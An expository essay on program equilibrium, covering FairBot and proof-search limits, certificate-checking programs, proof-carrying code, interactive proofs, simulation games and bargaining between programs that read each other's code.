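The comments on *AI cooperation in practice*, an early post on the forum LessWrong about proof-searching programs, include a rough estimate of the longest proof that brute-force search can find. A home computer can try every proof of up to about 50 bits, and a worldwide computing effort could reach 100. A computer the size of the universe, performing one operation per bit every Planck time (about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds), would reach about 500. Each symbol from a 30-symbol alphabet takes about 4.9 bits, so these limits correspond to roughly 10, 20 and 100 symbols. The post's author guessed that a proof of cooperation would take about 10,000 bits, or some 2,000 symbols.

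The P versus NP question concerns the gap between finding a proof and checking one. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems where every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) gives the example of a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route that visits every point of a network exactly once. Such a route may be hard to find, but anyone can check one by following it.

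The problem of deciding whether φ has a proof of at most k symbols is also in NP if time is measured against k, because the proof itself is the certificate. If P equalled NP, A could find any such proof in time polynomial in k. If P and NP differ, as most computer scientists expect, no method finds short proofs quickly in every instance, because this problem is as hard as any in NP. Particular proofs may still be easy to find.

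The theorems on FairBot leave out the computation needed to search for a proof, because they define FairBot's action by whether a short enough proof exists. Duclaux and colleagues follow the same convention in Lean. They call the search finite but impractical, and prove what each program would do rather than run it. A theorem that two FairBots cooperate therefore describes the result of a search that no machine could finish in practice.

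### A program that checks a supplied proof

One reader of the LessWrong post proposed that the programs give each other their proofs, so that neither has to search for one. Each program would receive its opponent's source code together with a certificate.

The version below adapts this idea to unequal players. Only B's owner supplies a certificate, x, which both programs can read. A(B, x) is the action A takes after reading B's code and x, and B(A, x) is the action B takes after reading A's code and x.

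```
A(B, certificate):
    S = "for every x, if A(B, x) = C, then B(A, x) = C"
    if the certificate has at most m symbols
       and is a valid proof of S:
        return C
    return D
```

B can be very simple:

```
B(A, certificate):
    run A(B, certificate) for at most T steps
    if the result is C:
        return C
    return D
```

B's owner can prove S without a search, because S follows from B's code. If A returns C on some certificate, B runs A on that certificate, gets C and returns C. The proof must also show that A finishes within T steps. A reads at most m symbols of any certificate and makes a limited number of checks, so A's owner can prove a limit on its running time once and publish the proof with the code.

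If the certificate is valid, A cooperates, B copies A's move, and each player gets 2. The argument doesn't need Löb's theorem. The budget m is now the length of the longest proof A can read, which on an ordinary computer can be millions of symbols instead of ten.

If the proof system is sound, A cannot be exploited, whoever writes the certificate. A returns D if the certificate is empty or too long, contains an invalid step, or proves some sentence other than S. If the certificate is a valid proof of S, then S is true, so B cooperates whenever A does. B's owner is also safe, because B returns C only after seeing A return C.

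### What the proof has to say, and about which inputs

The words "for every x" are essential. Suppose A instead accepted a proof of the simpler sentence "B cooperates with A when the certificate is empty". B's owner could submit a program that returns C if the certificate is empty and D otherwise. The simpler sentence would then be true and have a very short proof. A would accept this valid proof and cooperate, but the certificate containing it is not empty, so B would defect and A's owner would get 0.

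The sentence also cannot quote the actual certificate, because the sentence would then be longer than its own proof. S avoids this by covering all certificates at once.

The post's author asked how a player could quickly obtain a proof about both programs without knowing the other program in advance. B's owner could write the certificate after both programs are fixed, since A is safe with any certificate. Alternatively, B's owner could prove a more general sentence: "for every program P and every x, if P(B, x) returns C within T steps, then B(P, x) = C." This sentence names only B, so the proof can be prepared beforehand and used with every opponent. A must then check that its own time limit is at most T. But the general sentence also requires B to cooperate with CooperateBot, which B's owner may not want.

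In the LessWrong proposal, both players supply certificates and neither program runs the other. Each certificate must prove that its program cooperates with any program that has a valid certificate, so the definition of a valid certificate refers to itself. The proposer repaired this by giving the definition its own text as an input. The post's author objected that the definition can be written in many ways, and that a certificate written for one version might not satisfy another. The proposer conceded that the programs would cooperate only if their texts were similar enough, a weakness CliqueBot also has.

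S does not have this problem, because it refers to what A does and not to whether A has a valid certificate. The drawback is that B must run A, but a stronger party has enough computational power to do so.

A more cautious change to FairBot treats the certificate as a hint. A first checks whether the certificate proves "B cooperates with A" in at most m symbols. If it doesn't, A runs FairBot's full search. A's action is then the same for every certificate, since a valid one only gives A a proof that the search would have found anyway. All the theorems about FairBot still apply, and no sentence has to mention certificates. The same discussion makes the general point that, with clever search methods, B only has to see that A's shortcut either leads to cooperation or is followed by the full search.

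The hint saves time only if B cooperates. Against DefectBot there is no valid certificate, so A has to search to the end, which could take longer than the age of the universe. Stopping early would change the rule that the Löb argument relies on. The program that only checks certificates avoids this search, because it returns D as soon as the check fails.

### Proof-carrying code

Operating systems have a similar problem when an application supplies a routine to run inside the kernel, the core of the system, where a stray memory access can crash the whole machine. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had the supplier attach a proof that the routine is safe. They call the combination proof-carrying code. It works in four steps:

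1. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy, which includes rules of proof and a precondition describing the state in which the kernel will call the routine.
2. The supplier writes the routine and proves that it obeys the policy.
3. The kernel computes from the routine's code the exact sentence that needs proof, then checks the attached proof against that sentence.
4. If the proof is valid, the kernel runs the routine without any further safety checks.

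Their main test used packet filters, short routines that decide which network packets an application receives. A filter could read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards in its code. The figures below come from a 175 MHz computer.

| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size of code with proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
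| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds when the prover needed no human help, which was thousands of times longer than checking it took. The checker was about five pages of C code, short enough that a user who didn't trust it could write their own.

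The kernel works out for itself the sentence the proof must establish, so it never relies on the supplier's account of what the proof shows. If someone alters the code, the required sentence will usually change and the old proof will fail. If the proof still passes, the altered code is also safe. The certificate-checking program above also writes S itself.

A could use proof-carrying code instead of simulating B, even if B's output depends on A. A would check the proof without running B, so B could take a trillion steps. The safety theorem covers every starting state that meets the precondition, and that state can include A's source code. The policy can also include a postcondition, which must be true when the routine ends, such as "if A returned C, the result is C". If B calls A as a subroutine, the policy can specify what each may assume about the call. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997)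 describes this kind of interface for code that calls the host's functions.

The postcondition applies only if the routine ends. Packet filters always end because they cannot jump backwards, but a program with loops needs a separate proof that it halts. The supplier must also provide a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. Necula considers finding invariants the main difficulty in writing these proofs. The supplier can make the proof easier to write by adding run-time checks to the code. In B, the line that runs A and copies its C has this effect, because the proof does not have to cover whatever else B computes.

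The kernel has to read all of the code to work out the required sentence. A program that takes a long time to run may be easy to certify if its code is short, but a neural network with 10¹² parameters may be too long for A to read.

### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, the verifier sends random questions to the prover and judges the answers, whereas a written proof is fixed before the verifier sees it. The prover can make the verifier accept a true claim, but no prover, however powerful, can make it accept a false one except with negligible probability (Goldreich, 2017, *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*).

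In the sum-check protocol, designed by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, a verifier can expose a false claim about a long calculation by asking a few random questions. For example, the values of the polynomial P(x, y) = x + 2xy + 3y at the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 10. Suppose the prover claims they add up to 12. All calculations use remainders after division by 101.

1. The verifier asks for the sum over y as a formula in x. The correct answer is 4x + 3, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 10. To support the claim of 12, the prover must send a different line, such as 4x + 4.
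2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5. The false line gives 24 there, while the correct value is 23. The prover now has to defend 24.
3. The verifier asks for P(5, y) as a formula in y. The correct answer is 13y + 5, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 23. The prover needs 24 and sends, for example, 14y + 5.
4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 7, and calculates P(5, 7) itself. The result is 96, but the prover's line gives 103, which leaves a remainder of 2. The verifier rejects the claim.

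Two different lines agree on at most one of the 101 possible values, so the false claim goes undetected with probability at most 2/101, about 2 per cent. With 40 variables, the sum would have about a trillion terms, but the verifier would need only 40 rounds and one evaluation of P. The verifier can make the probability of error as small as it likes by using a larger set of numbers.

Adi Shamir extended this method to every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. A search through all strings of up to k symbols uses little memory, because the computer can reuse the same space for each string. A powerful enough prover could therefore demonstrate to A that a proof search failed, even though a written proof of the failure might be too long for A's budget. This would solve the problem with PrudentBot in principle, but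 the prover needs more than polynomial time in the known protocols.

### Delegated computation

Goldwasser and colleagues, who first presented their result in 2008, made the honest prover efficient as well. Their protocol is meant for a weak device that delegates a calculation to a stronger one and then checks the answer.

They describe the calculation as a circuit with S gates arranged in d layers, where each layer waits for the one before. If the input has length n, the costs are:

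- The prover's time is polynomial in S.
- The verifier's time is n times a polynomial in d and log S.
- The amount of communication is d times a polynomial in log S.

The circuit must be regular enough for a program with very little memory to generate it, so that the verifier never has to write it out. The verifier accepts a false answer with probability at most 1/2 in one run, and 20 independent runs reduce this to less than one in a million.

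These costs favour calculations that many processors can share. If B does a trillion operations in 50 layers, A's work depends mainly on the length of the input and the number of layers. If B counts to a trillion one step at a time, there are about a trillion layers and A saves nothing. Goldreich describes a protocol by Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum that covers polynomial-time calculations with small memory, even if none of the steps can run in parallel. Counting to a trillion takes only about 40 bits of memory, so this protocol suits it well.

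Some problems with no obvious short certificate also have efficient protocols. In a network of 1,000 people, one can prove that four people all know one another by naming them. Proving that no such group exists by checking every set of four people would take about 41 billion checks. Goldreich gives an interactive proof that no such group exists, in which the verifier's time is almost proportional to the size of the network and the prover's time is polynomial.

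The calculation must also be one that a computer can do with an almost linear amount of memory if the verifier's time is to be almost linear in the input. Systems called arguments cover every polynomial-time calculation, but the known ones rely on cryptographic assumptions, for example that the prover can't find two files with the same hash (a short fingerprint of a file). A stronger party that could break the cryptography could deceive A. This is a serious disadvantage compared with an interactive proof when A doesn't know how strong its opponent is.

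A can delegate the simulation of B to B's owner if B's decision depends only on A's source code. The owner runs B on that code and proves the result to A. If B's decision depends on A's action, there is no finished run to prove, because B can't finish until it knows what A will do, and A chooses its action after the exchange with the owner.

We infer from these results that B's owner can solve this by dividing B into two parts. The first part is a long calculation that assumes that A cooperates and returns an action. It can finish before the exchange begins, so the prover can show A that the result is C. The second part is a short outer routine that runs after the exchange and replays A's side of the recorded conversation. If A cooperated, the routine returns the result of the long calculation, and otherwise it returns D. A can check a written proof about the outer routine and use the interactive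 proof only for the long calculation. The prover must not learn A's random numbers in advance, because it could then prepare false answers that pass at those values.

When A uses the protocol this way, it is no longer strictly unexploitable. If the protocol accepts a false claim with probability δ, a defector's best attempt reduces A's expected payoff from 1 to 1 − δ. After 20 runs, the loss is less than a millionth.

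### A case with 159,000 lines

The Lean development by Duclaux and colleagues is a large example of this division of labour, with about 159,000 lines and some 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code over about two months. The human authors designed the definitions, theorem statements and overall structure.

Readers can trust the results without reading all 159,000 lines because Lean's kernel, the small program that checks its proofs, verifies every theorem. It therefore doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote a proof. The development uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones and contains no unfinished proofs.

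People do have to read ten definitions, including those for the axioms, how to count the symbols in a proof, what □ₖ means, how sentences name programs, and what it means for a program to play an action. The definitions rely on Foundation, an existing Lean library of mathematical logic, which readers also have to trust. The kernel can't check whether any of these definitions has its intended meaning. If the definition of length counted lines instead of symbols, the kernel could still accept theorems about it, but they would have little bearing on a FairBot with limited storage.

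The theorems label an outcome "universal" if it holds for every budget and "eventual" if it holds only for sufficiently large ones. FairBot's defection against CUPOD is universal. A designer who overlooked the word "eventual" in a theorem about cooperation might submit a FairBot with a budget of 10,000 symbols and expect it to cooperate, although the theorem does not guarantee cooperation at that size.

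A weaker party also has to choose the axioms for describing real programs. In an example from Necula and Lee, adding a number to x and then subtracting it gives x again for ordinary integers. A processor with 64-bit registers keeps only the remainder after division by 2⁶⁴, so there the rule holds only if x is already a valid register value. If a safety policy included the rule without this condition, the proof system would be unsound for that machine, and a supplier might be able to prove that unsafe code is safe. Necula admits choosing the arithmetic axioms "a bit haphazardly", adding more as the need arose. A weaker party that added axioms whenever B's owner asked for them could lose its protection in this way, even if the checker worked perfectly. Whatever the axioms, a proof about the displayed code does not establish that B's owner runs that code.

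A definition can also easily leave out time. In the Lean development, a program plays an action if it returns that action after any finite number of steps, however large. This suits theorems about FairBot, whose search could take longer than any computer could run. In a game with a deadline, a proof of "B returns C" in this sense would not protect A, because B might still be running when the game ends. A's owner would have to define the claim as "B returns C within the time allowed", and B's owner would have to prove that B meets the time limit too.

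## What the stronger party gains by being provable, and on what terms it cooperates

Most of what makes A's task easier burdens B's owner, who may have to rewrite B so that its cooperation has a short proof, prepare a certificate, or publish code that competitors can study. The owner is free to refuse. Oesterheld said on AXRP, Filan's podcast, that a charity which lets an AI system manage its donations could show others the system's source code, but could equally say nothing about how it works, in which case no program game takes place.

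### What provability is worth

Suppose A's owner has submitted FairBot with budget m and cannot change it. B's owner then cannot get the payoff of 3, because FairBot never cooperates with a defector.

| What B does when it reads A | What A does | B's owner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, and a proof fits within m | C | 2 |
| Cooperates, but no proof fits within m | D | 0 |
| Defects | D | 1 |

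B's owner can get at most 1 without a proof and gets 2 from provable cooperation. If making B provable reduces the owner's payoff by k, the owner ends up with 2 − k and should make the change whenever k is less than 1. For example, a rewrite with k = 0.4 leaves 1.6. This calculation doesn't depend on how powerful B is, but A's budget m affects k, since a larger m constrains B's designer less.

If A were CooperateBot, B's owner could submit DefectBot and collect 3 without proving anything, while A's owner would get 0. B's owner has a reason to pay to make B's cooperation provable only because A refuses to cooperate without a proof. If the owner thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that A is FairBot, it should pay at most 0.7, assuming the rewritten program does as well as the old one against everything else A might be.

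### Whether the weaker party's commitment holds

FairBot combines a threat to defect if it finds no proof with a promise to cooperate if it finds one. The threat is credible because defection dominates, so A's owner loses nothing by carrying it out.

The promise is harder to keep, because A's owner would get 3 instead of 2 by defecting if B were going to cooperate anyway. Two conditions remove the temptation. B's cooperation must depend on A's code, so that replacing A with DefectBot makes B defect too. A's owner must also be unable to change the code after B has read it.

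B's owner could break the first condition by submitting CooperateBot to save effort. CooperateBot has the shortest proof of cooperation of any program, and FairBot would accept it, but A's owner would then do better by submitting DefectBot. B therefore has to be easy to verify and still cooperate only conditionally, which requires B to do some reasoning of its own.

### When reasoning has a price

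In one variant of the program game, each owner pays a small fee t for every layer of reasoning in the submitted program. The fee is zero for CooperateBot and DefectBot, t for FairBot, and 2t for PrudentBot, because PrudentBot also checks that its opponent defects against DefectBot. The proof searches have no length limit.

Even a tiny fee stops two FairBots from being an equilibrium. The chain of best replies runs as follows:

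1. Against FairBot, CooperateBot earns 2 and another FairBot earns only 2 − t. The best reply is CooperateBot.
2. Against CooperateBot, DefectBot earns 3. The best reply is DefectBot.
3. Against DefectBot, no program can earn more than 1, and DefectBot earns that without paying a fee. The best reply is DefectBot again.

Among these four programs, two DefectBots are the only equilibrium in which neither owner randomises. Cooperation survives if the owners choose their programs at random. When t is at most 1/3, there is an equilibrium in which each owner submits CooperateBot with probability t, PrudentBot with probability t/2 and FairBot the rest of the time. With t = 0.1, these probabilities are 10, 5 and 85 per cent. The three programs then earn the same amount:

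- CooperateBot gets 2 except against PrudentBot, so it averages 0.95 × 2 = 1.9.
- FairBot always gets 2 and pays 0.1, which leaves 1.9.
- PrudentBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and 2 from the others, an average of 2.1, and pays 0.2, which also leaves 1.9.

DefectBot would average only 1.2. The occasional PrudentBot deters owners from always submitting CooperateBot. The extra payoff PrudentBot gets from exploiting CooperateBot makes up for the computation its second layer of reasoning requires.

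This equilibrium is unstable when populations of programs evolve. In simulations with a small fee, nearly all starting populations led to a cycle. FairBots made up almost the whole population most of the time, but CooperateBots slowly spread because they avoided the fee. PrudentBots then multiplied by exploiting the CooperateBots, and FairBots replaced the PrudentBots. DefectBots stayed rare throughout.

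### When only the weaker party pays

The model deducts the same amount per layer from both sides' payoffs, but computation that strains a phone is negligible for a data centre. Suppose instead that each layer reduces the payoff of A's owner by t and leaves that of B's owner unchanged. The results below follow from payoffs that are otherwise the same, though the original model doesn't cover this case.

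There is now an equilibrium without randomising in which A is FairBot and B is PrudentBot. A's owner gets 2 − t, but would get 0 with CooperateBot, which PrudentBot exploits, and 1 with DefectBot. B's owner gets 2, the most anyone can get from FairBot, and would save no fee by choosing a simpler program. The stronger party's extra reasoning thus keeps the weaker party from switching to CooperateBot. This reasoning isn't needed every time. With t = 0.1, A's owner has no reason to switch to CooperateBot as long as B is PrudentBot at least 5 per cent of the time and FairBot otherwise.

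If B's owner pays even a very small fee s, its best reply to FairBot becomes CooperateBot, and the owners have to randomise again. Each owner's probabilities have to leave the other owner indifferent between programs, so they depend on the *other* owner's fee. The table uses t = 0.1 and s = 0.001.

| | A's owner | B's owner |
|---|---|---|
| Submits FairBot | 99.85% | 85% |
| Submits CooperateBot | 0.1% | 10% |
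| Submits PrudentBot | 0.05% | 5% |
| Expects, after the fee | 1.9 | 1.999 |

Oddly, the stronger party is the one that more often cooperates without checking. Two DefectBots remain an equilibrium under every combination of fees.

The fee is a crude measure of the work a proof takes, because it is the same for every opponent. Proving that CooperateBot cooperates takes far less work than proving that another FairBot does. A fee based on the length of the proof would be more realistic, and would give B's owner another reason to write simple code.

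### One side can simulate the other

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a game in which only one player can simulate the other, and must pay to do so. Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI system from a company, Bobble, manage it. If the system cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000. Without simulation, Bobble defects with high probability in every equilibrium, so Alice walks away and neither gains anything.

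Bobble then shares part of the code, and for $7,000 Alice can hire a programmer to run the system in a sandbox and learn what it will do. This creates an equilibrium with cooperation, although neither side behaves perfectly:

- Bobble defects 7 per cent of the time. Trusting blindly and paying for the simulation are then equally good for Alice.
- Alice simulates five times in six and trusts blindly otherwise. A defecting Bobble gets $150,000 one time in six, an average of $25,000, which is exactly what it gets by cooperating.

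Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. If the simulation became cheaper, Alice would still use it five times in six, because that rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs, but Bobble would defect less often. If it cost $1,000, Bobble would defect 1 per cent of the time, and Alice's average gain would rise to $23,750.

These payoffs also determine how readable Bobble should make its code. The cooperative equilibrium requires a simulation cost of at most $20,000, because above that Alice does better by walking away. If the programmer would charge $30,000, Bobble gains by simplifying the code until the job costs $15,000. Simplifying it further would benefit only Alice. A follow-up study, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), notes that a player who wants trust might make its robot easier to understand or even subsidise the simulation.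 If the subsidy covers only part of the cost, there is still a bad equilibrium in which Bobble defects and Alice walks away without simulating. If the subsidy exceeds the cost, Alice always simulates, and Bobble's best choice is to cooperate.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that when lack of trust is the only obstacle, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players, provided that simulating lowers the simulator's payoff slightly enough. The theorem requires that both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player committed to an action first and the simulator then chose its best reply. It also excludes certain ties in the payoffs.

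The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma fails this condition. Alice's best reply to a cooperator is to defect, so if she learned that B cooperates, she would exploit it. FairBot avoids this problem because its code commits it to rewarding cooperation, whereas Kovařík and colleagues assume that a simulator always chooses what is best for it after running the simulation.

### When simulation hurts

In other games, simulation can harm one player or both. Kovařík and colleagues describe two business partners who each earn 100 from a joint project. One of them then protects their own savings with a four-letter password. If the other partner can easily simulate the choice of password, the savings are no longer safe, so their owner refuses the project and both partners get nothing.

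Simulation can also hurt the player who does it, even when it is free and voluntary. Kovařík and colleagues show this with the following game, in which Alice chooses the row and Bob the column. Alice's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Left is better for Bob whatever Alice does, so Alice plays Down and gets 2. If Alice is certain to simulate Bob, she sees his choice before she replies, so he can commit to Right. Her best reply is then Up, which gives her 1 and Bob 2.

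The same thing happens in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If Alice is sure to read the other car's program, that car's owner can write one that never swerves, and Alice's best reply is to swerve. A weaker party that reads the stronger party's code and then picks its best reply is open to this kind of threat. It needs to have a rule for how it will respond before the stronger party chooses its program.

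### Agent Simulates Predictor

A stronger party can also lose by knowing too much about a weaker one. The standard example modifies Newcomb's problem, in which an agent may take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. In the modified version, the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out the prediction. The contents of the closed box then seem fixed, and taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more. But the weaker predictor can foresee this reasoning without simulating all of it, so it leaves the closed box empty.

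*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* takes the problem from Gary Drescher, credits a formal model to Vladimir Slepnev, and works out two cases. The agent looks for proofs that an action leads to a particular payoff, starting with the highest payoff, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof.

| | Predictor searches | Agent searches | Agent takes | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
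| Case 1 | All proofs in Peano Arithmetic | ZFC proofs up to a large limit | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Case 2 | ZFC proofs up to a large limit | All proofs in Peano Arithmetic | Both boxes | $1,000 |

In the first case, the agent's axioms prove that Peano Arithmetic is sound, so the agent can prove that the predictor will predict one box exactly when the agent takes one box. In the second case, the agent searches longer than the predictor. It can trace the predictor's finite search to the end and prove what is in the closed box, but it can't prove that the predictor's axioms are reliable. Whether the box is full or empty, the agent proves that taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than the closed box alone. The predictor can prove all this too, so it leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000, a thousandth of what it gets in the first case.

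A commenter on the post suggests that the agent may be right to take both boxes, since it can't establish that the predictor's axioms are consistent. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent proves that taking one box would bring nothing and finds no proof that it would bring the million.

B's owner can make the same mistake against FairBot. Suppose B first works out A's action and then chooses the best reply to it. B always defects, since defection is the best reply to either action. A therefore finds no proof that B cooperates, and each player gets 1. To get 2, B must follow the rule "if A cooperates, cooperate", even when it has worked out that A cooperates and would gain another unit by defecting.

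### The tyranny of the weak

In repeated games, a weaker player can use its opponent's ability to adapt. In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, Gilboa and Samet (1989) consider a player whose strategy must be a connected finite automaton, facing an opponent with no such limit. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. Its state determines its next move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. "Connected" means that the opponent can steer it from any state to any other, so no early mistake leads to permanent punishment.

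Gilboa and Samet prove that the unlimited player has a dominant strategy, one that does as well in the long run as any other against every such automaton. The player can explore how the automaton behaves and then play the best reply. They also show that the weaker player can sometimes use this to "blackmail" the stronger one. In a zero-sum game, however, the stronger player can hold the automaton down to the payoff the automaton could guarantee itself.

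In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0, A can carry out the blackmail with a six-state automaton. A repeats the sequence D, D, C, C, C as long as B cooperates in every round. If B defects, A moves to the sixth state and defects until B cooperates once, then restarts the sequence.

B gets 0, 0, 2, 2 and 2 by always cooperating, an average of 1.2 per round. Always defecting would give it an average of 1. The most tempting alternative is to defect only in the last round of the cycle, which gives B 0, 0, 2, 2 and 3, then 0 in the sixth state, an average of about 1.17. B therefore does best by always cooperating, and A averages 2.4, twice as much as B. A profits from B's skill at finding the best reply, since an opponent too limited to learn the pattern might never give A this payoff.

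Fortnow and Whang (1994) explain in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* why the requirement that the automaton be connected matters. A "vengeful" automaton might punish the opponent forever for one early move, and no strategy can avoid all such punishments before learning which moves trigger them. Their own theorem covers all finite automata, but it applies only to what the stronger player can still achieve after an initial learning period.

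Learning can also take a very long time. Fortnow and Whang describe an automaton that defects until its opponent plays a secret sequence of moves, or password. An automaton with 41 states has a 40-move password, so there are about a trillion possibilities to try. If the weaker player can run any program that finishes in polynomial time, the result fails altogether. Some such programs have a best reply that no computer can find or even approximate. The tyranny of the weak therefore depends on the weaker player being simple enough to understand. In a program game, A can speed up the learning by showing its code, since B can then read the pattern or password there.

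### Many possible agreements

The ability to verify an agreement does not determine which agreement the players will make. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) studies devices that choose a player's action after seeing the other player's device. Examples include programs that read each other and lawyers who behave differently depending on who represents the other side. For any finite two-player game, the paper constructs a set of devices whose equilibria can produce every possible combination of average payoffs in which each player gets at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. Either player may also decline to commit and play the original game.

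This goes further than Tennenholtz's theorem, which only covers payoffs that the players can reach by randomising independently. Suppose two players each choose to fight or give way. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both give way, they get nothing. If they randomise independently and fight with the same probability, they average at most 3.125 each. If they toss a shared coin to decide who gives way, they average 5 each.

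The players can make the toss fair without a trusted third party. Each puts a random number between 0 and 1 in its device before seeing the other's, and the fractional part of the sum decides the outcome. Because neither player can adjust its number to the other's, the result is uniformly random if either number is.

Kalai and colleagues also suggest a coin toss with open messages, in which each player submits the product of either two or three large primes and the outcome depends on whether both products have the same number of prime factors. The scheme assumes that only the player who submitted a product can factor it. This makes it a poor choice for a weaker party, because a stronger party that could factor the weaker party's number before submitting its own would decide the result.

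With so many equilibria, the players still have to settle on one. Kalai and colleagues compare the players to a buyer and seller in an estate agent's office with a large supply of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. The two are likely to sign the same contract if they can talk first, but talking doesn't determine whose preferred contract it is.

### Dividing ten units

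Suppose A and B can share 10 units. Each program states a demand. If the demands add up to at most 10, each side receives what it asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

Any two positive demands that add up to 10 form an equilibrium. If each side demands 5, a side that asks for more gets nothing and one that asks for less gets less. The same is true at 1 and 9. Both programs can be short and transparent, so that each owner can verify exactly what the other will do, but transparency doesn't favour an equal division over a very unequal one.

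The order in which the owners commit makes a large difference.

| Order of commitment | A's demand | B's demand | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's owner commits first | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| B's owner commits first | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Both commit at once and expect an equal split | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both commit at once and hope the other yields | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

If B's owner has irrevocably submitted a program that demands 9, A's owner can take 1 or get nothing. This doesn't depend on B's computing power, so the owner of a program running on a phone can do the same to the owner of one running in a data centre by committing first. But extra power may help B's owner predict what A's owner will do. If B's owner can tell that A's owner will accept 1, B's owner can safely demand 9 even when both submit at the same time.

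FairBot could carry out its threat to defect at no loss, but A's owner loses 1 by refusing a share of 1. Once B's program is fixed, A's owner would therefore rather not carry out such a threat. The threat can influence B's demand only if A's program contains the rule "refuse any division that gives A less than 5" before B's owner chooses, and B's owner can read it. B's best demand is then 5.

The same dispute can arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma. B's owner could seek Oesterheld's unequal equilibrium, which gives A's owner 1.2 and B's owner 2.4, by submitting a program that cooperates 60 per cent of the time with an unconditional cooperator and defects against everyone else. FairBot finds no proof that B will certainly cooperate, so it defects, and each player gets 1. B's owner does better to offer full cooperation and get 2 if A's FairBot was fixed first, but if B's program was fixed first,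 A's owner gets 0.2 less by using FairBot than by cooperating unconditionally.

Rigid rules can leave both sides with nothing, as happens when each program refuses to accept less than 6. A's owner can reduce this loss by having A accept unfair demands some of the time. Suppose A always accepts a demand of up to 5, and accepts a higher demand b with probability 4.9/b. A demand of 7 then succeeds 70 per cent of the time and gives B's owner an expected 4.9, so B's owner does better by demanding 5, which A is certain to accept. If B's owner demands 7 anyway, by mistake or because of a different idea of fairness, A's owner still expects 2.1 instead of 0. The rule deters B's owner only if A's random draw is independent of anything B can predict, since otherwise B could demand 7 only when A was going to accept.

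## Deciding on a partial or imperfect reading of the code

FairBot is safe because A has B's complete code and cooperates only if it finds a valid proof that B cooperates. If A sees only part of the code, or relies on a reader that makes mistakes, A may cooperate with a program that defects.

### Cooperating when enough of the evidence is good

In the partial-reading model of Duclaux and colleagues, A receives a belief instead of B's text. The belief assigns a probability to each program on the list that both owners choose from. A transparency map determines which belief A receives for each program that B's owner might submit. If the map always gives the true program a probability of 1, the model is the ordinary program game. If it gives the same belief for every program, A learns nothing, and choosing a program amounts to choosing C or D.

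TauDupocBot, a modified FairBot, cooperates only if the programs that pass its proof search have a total probability of at least α, a caution level between 0 and 1. A program passes if a proof of at most k symbols shows that the program cooperates when it is certain that it faces TauDupocBot.

Suppose A's caution is 0.7 and it assigns an 80 per cent probability to B being FairBot and 20 per cent to B being DefectBot. A cooperates, and if B is in fact DefectBot, A's owner gets 0 even though every proof was correct. Raising the caution to 1 doesn't fully restore FairBot's guarantee, because the proofs concern programs that read their opponents perfectly, while the real B may read A imperfectly and defect as a result.

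With payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0, a caution of at least 0.5 protects A on average if the belief is accurate and the programs that pass do cooperate. A then expects at least 2 × 0.5 = 1 when it cooperates, and it always gets at least 1 when it defects. But B's owner chooses a program deliberately rather than at random. An owner who knows the map can pick the defector that looks most like a cooperator, and A may then get 0 every time.

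### When a player can change its action unseen

Duclaux and colleagues identify a condition under which reading the other program achieves nothing. A player has undetectable deviations if, whatever program it might submit and whatever belief that program might receive, the player could switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent and takes any action the player wants. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game, as long as nobody randomises. The proof is short:

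1. Take a program equilibrium in which A plays a and B plays b.
2. Let b′ be B's best reply to a in the original game. B's owner can switch to a program that looks the same to A and plays b′.
3. A receives the same belief as before, so it still plays a. B's owner now gets the payoff for playing b′ against a.
4. In an equilibrium this switch can't be an improvement, so b was already a best reply to a. The same argument applies to A, so a and b form a Nash equilibrium.
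5. Conversely, take any Nash equilibrium and let each program always play its part. Neither program reacts to what it sees, so neither owner gains by switching.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual defection remains.

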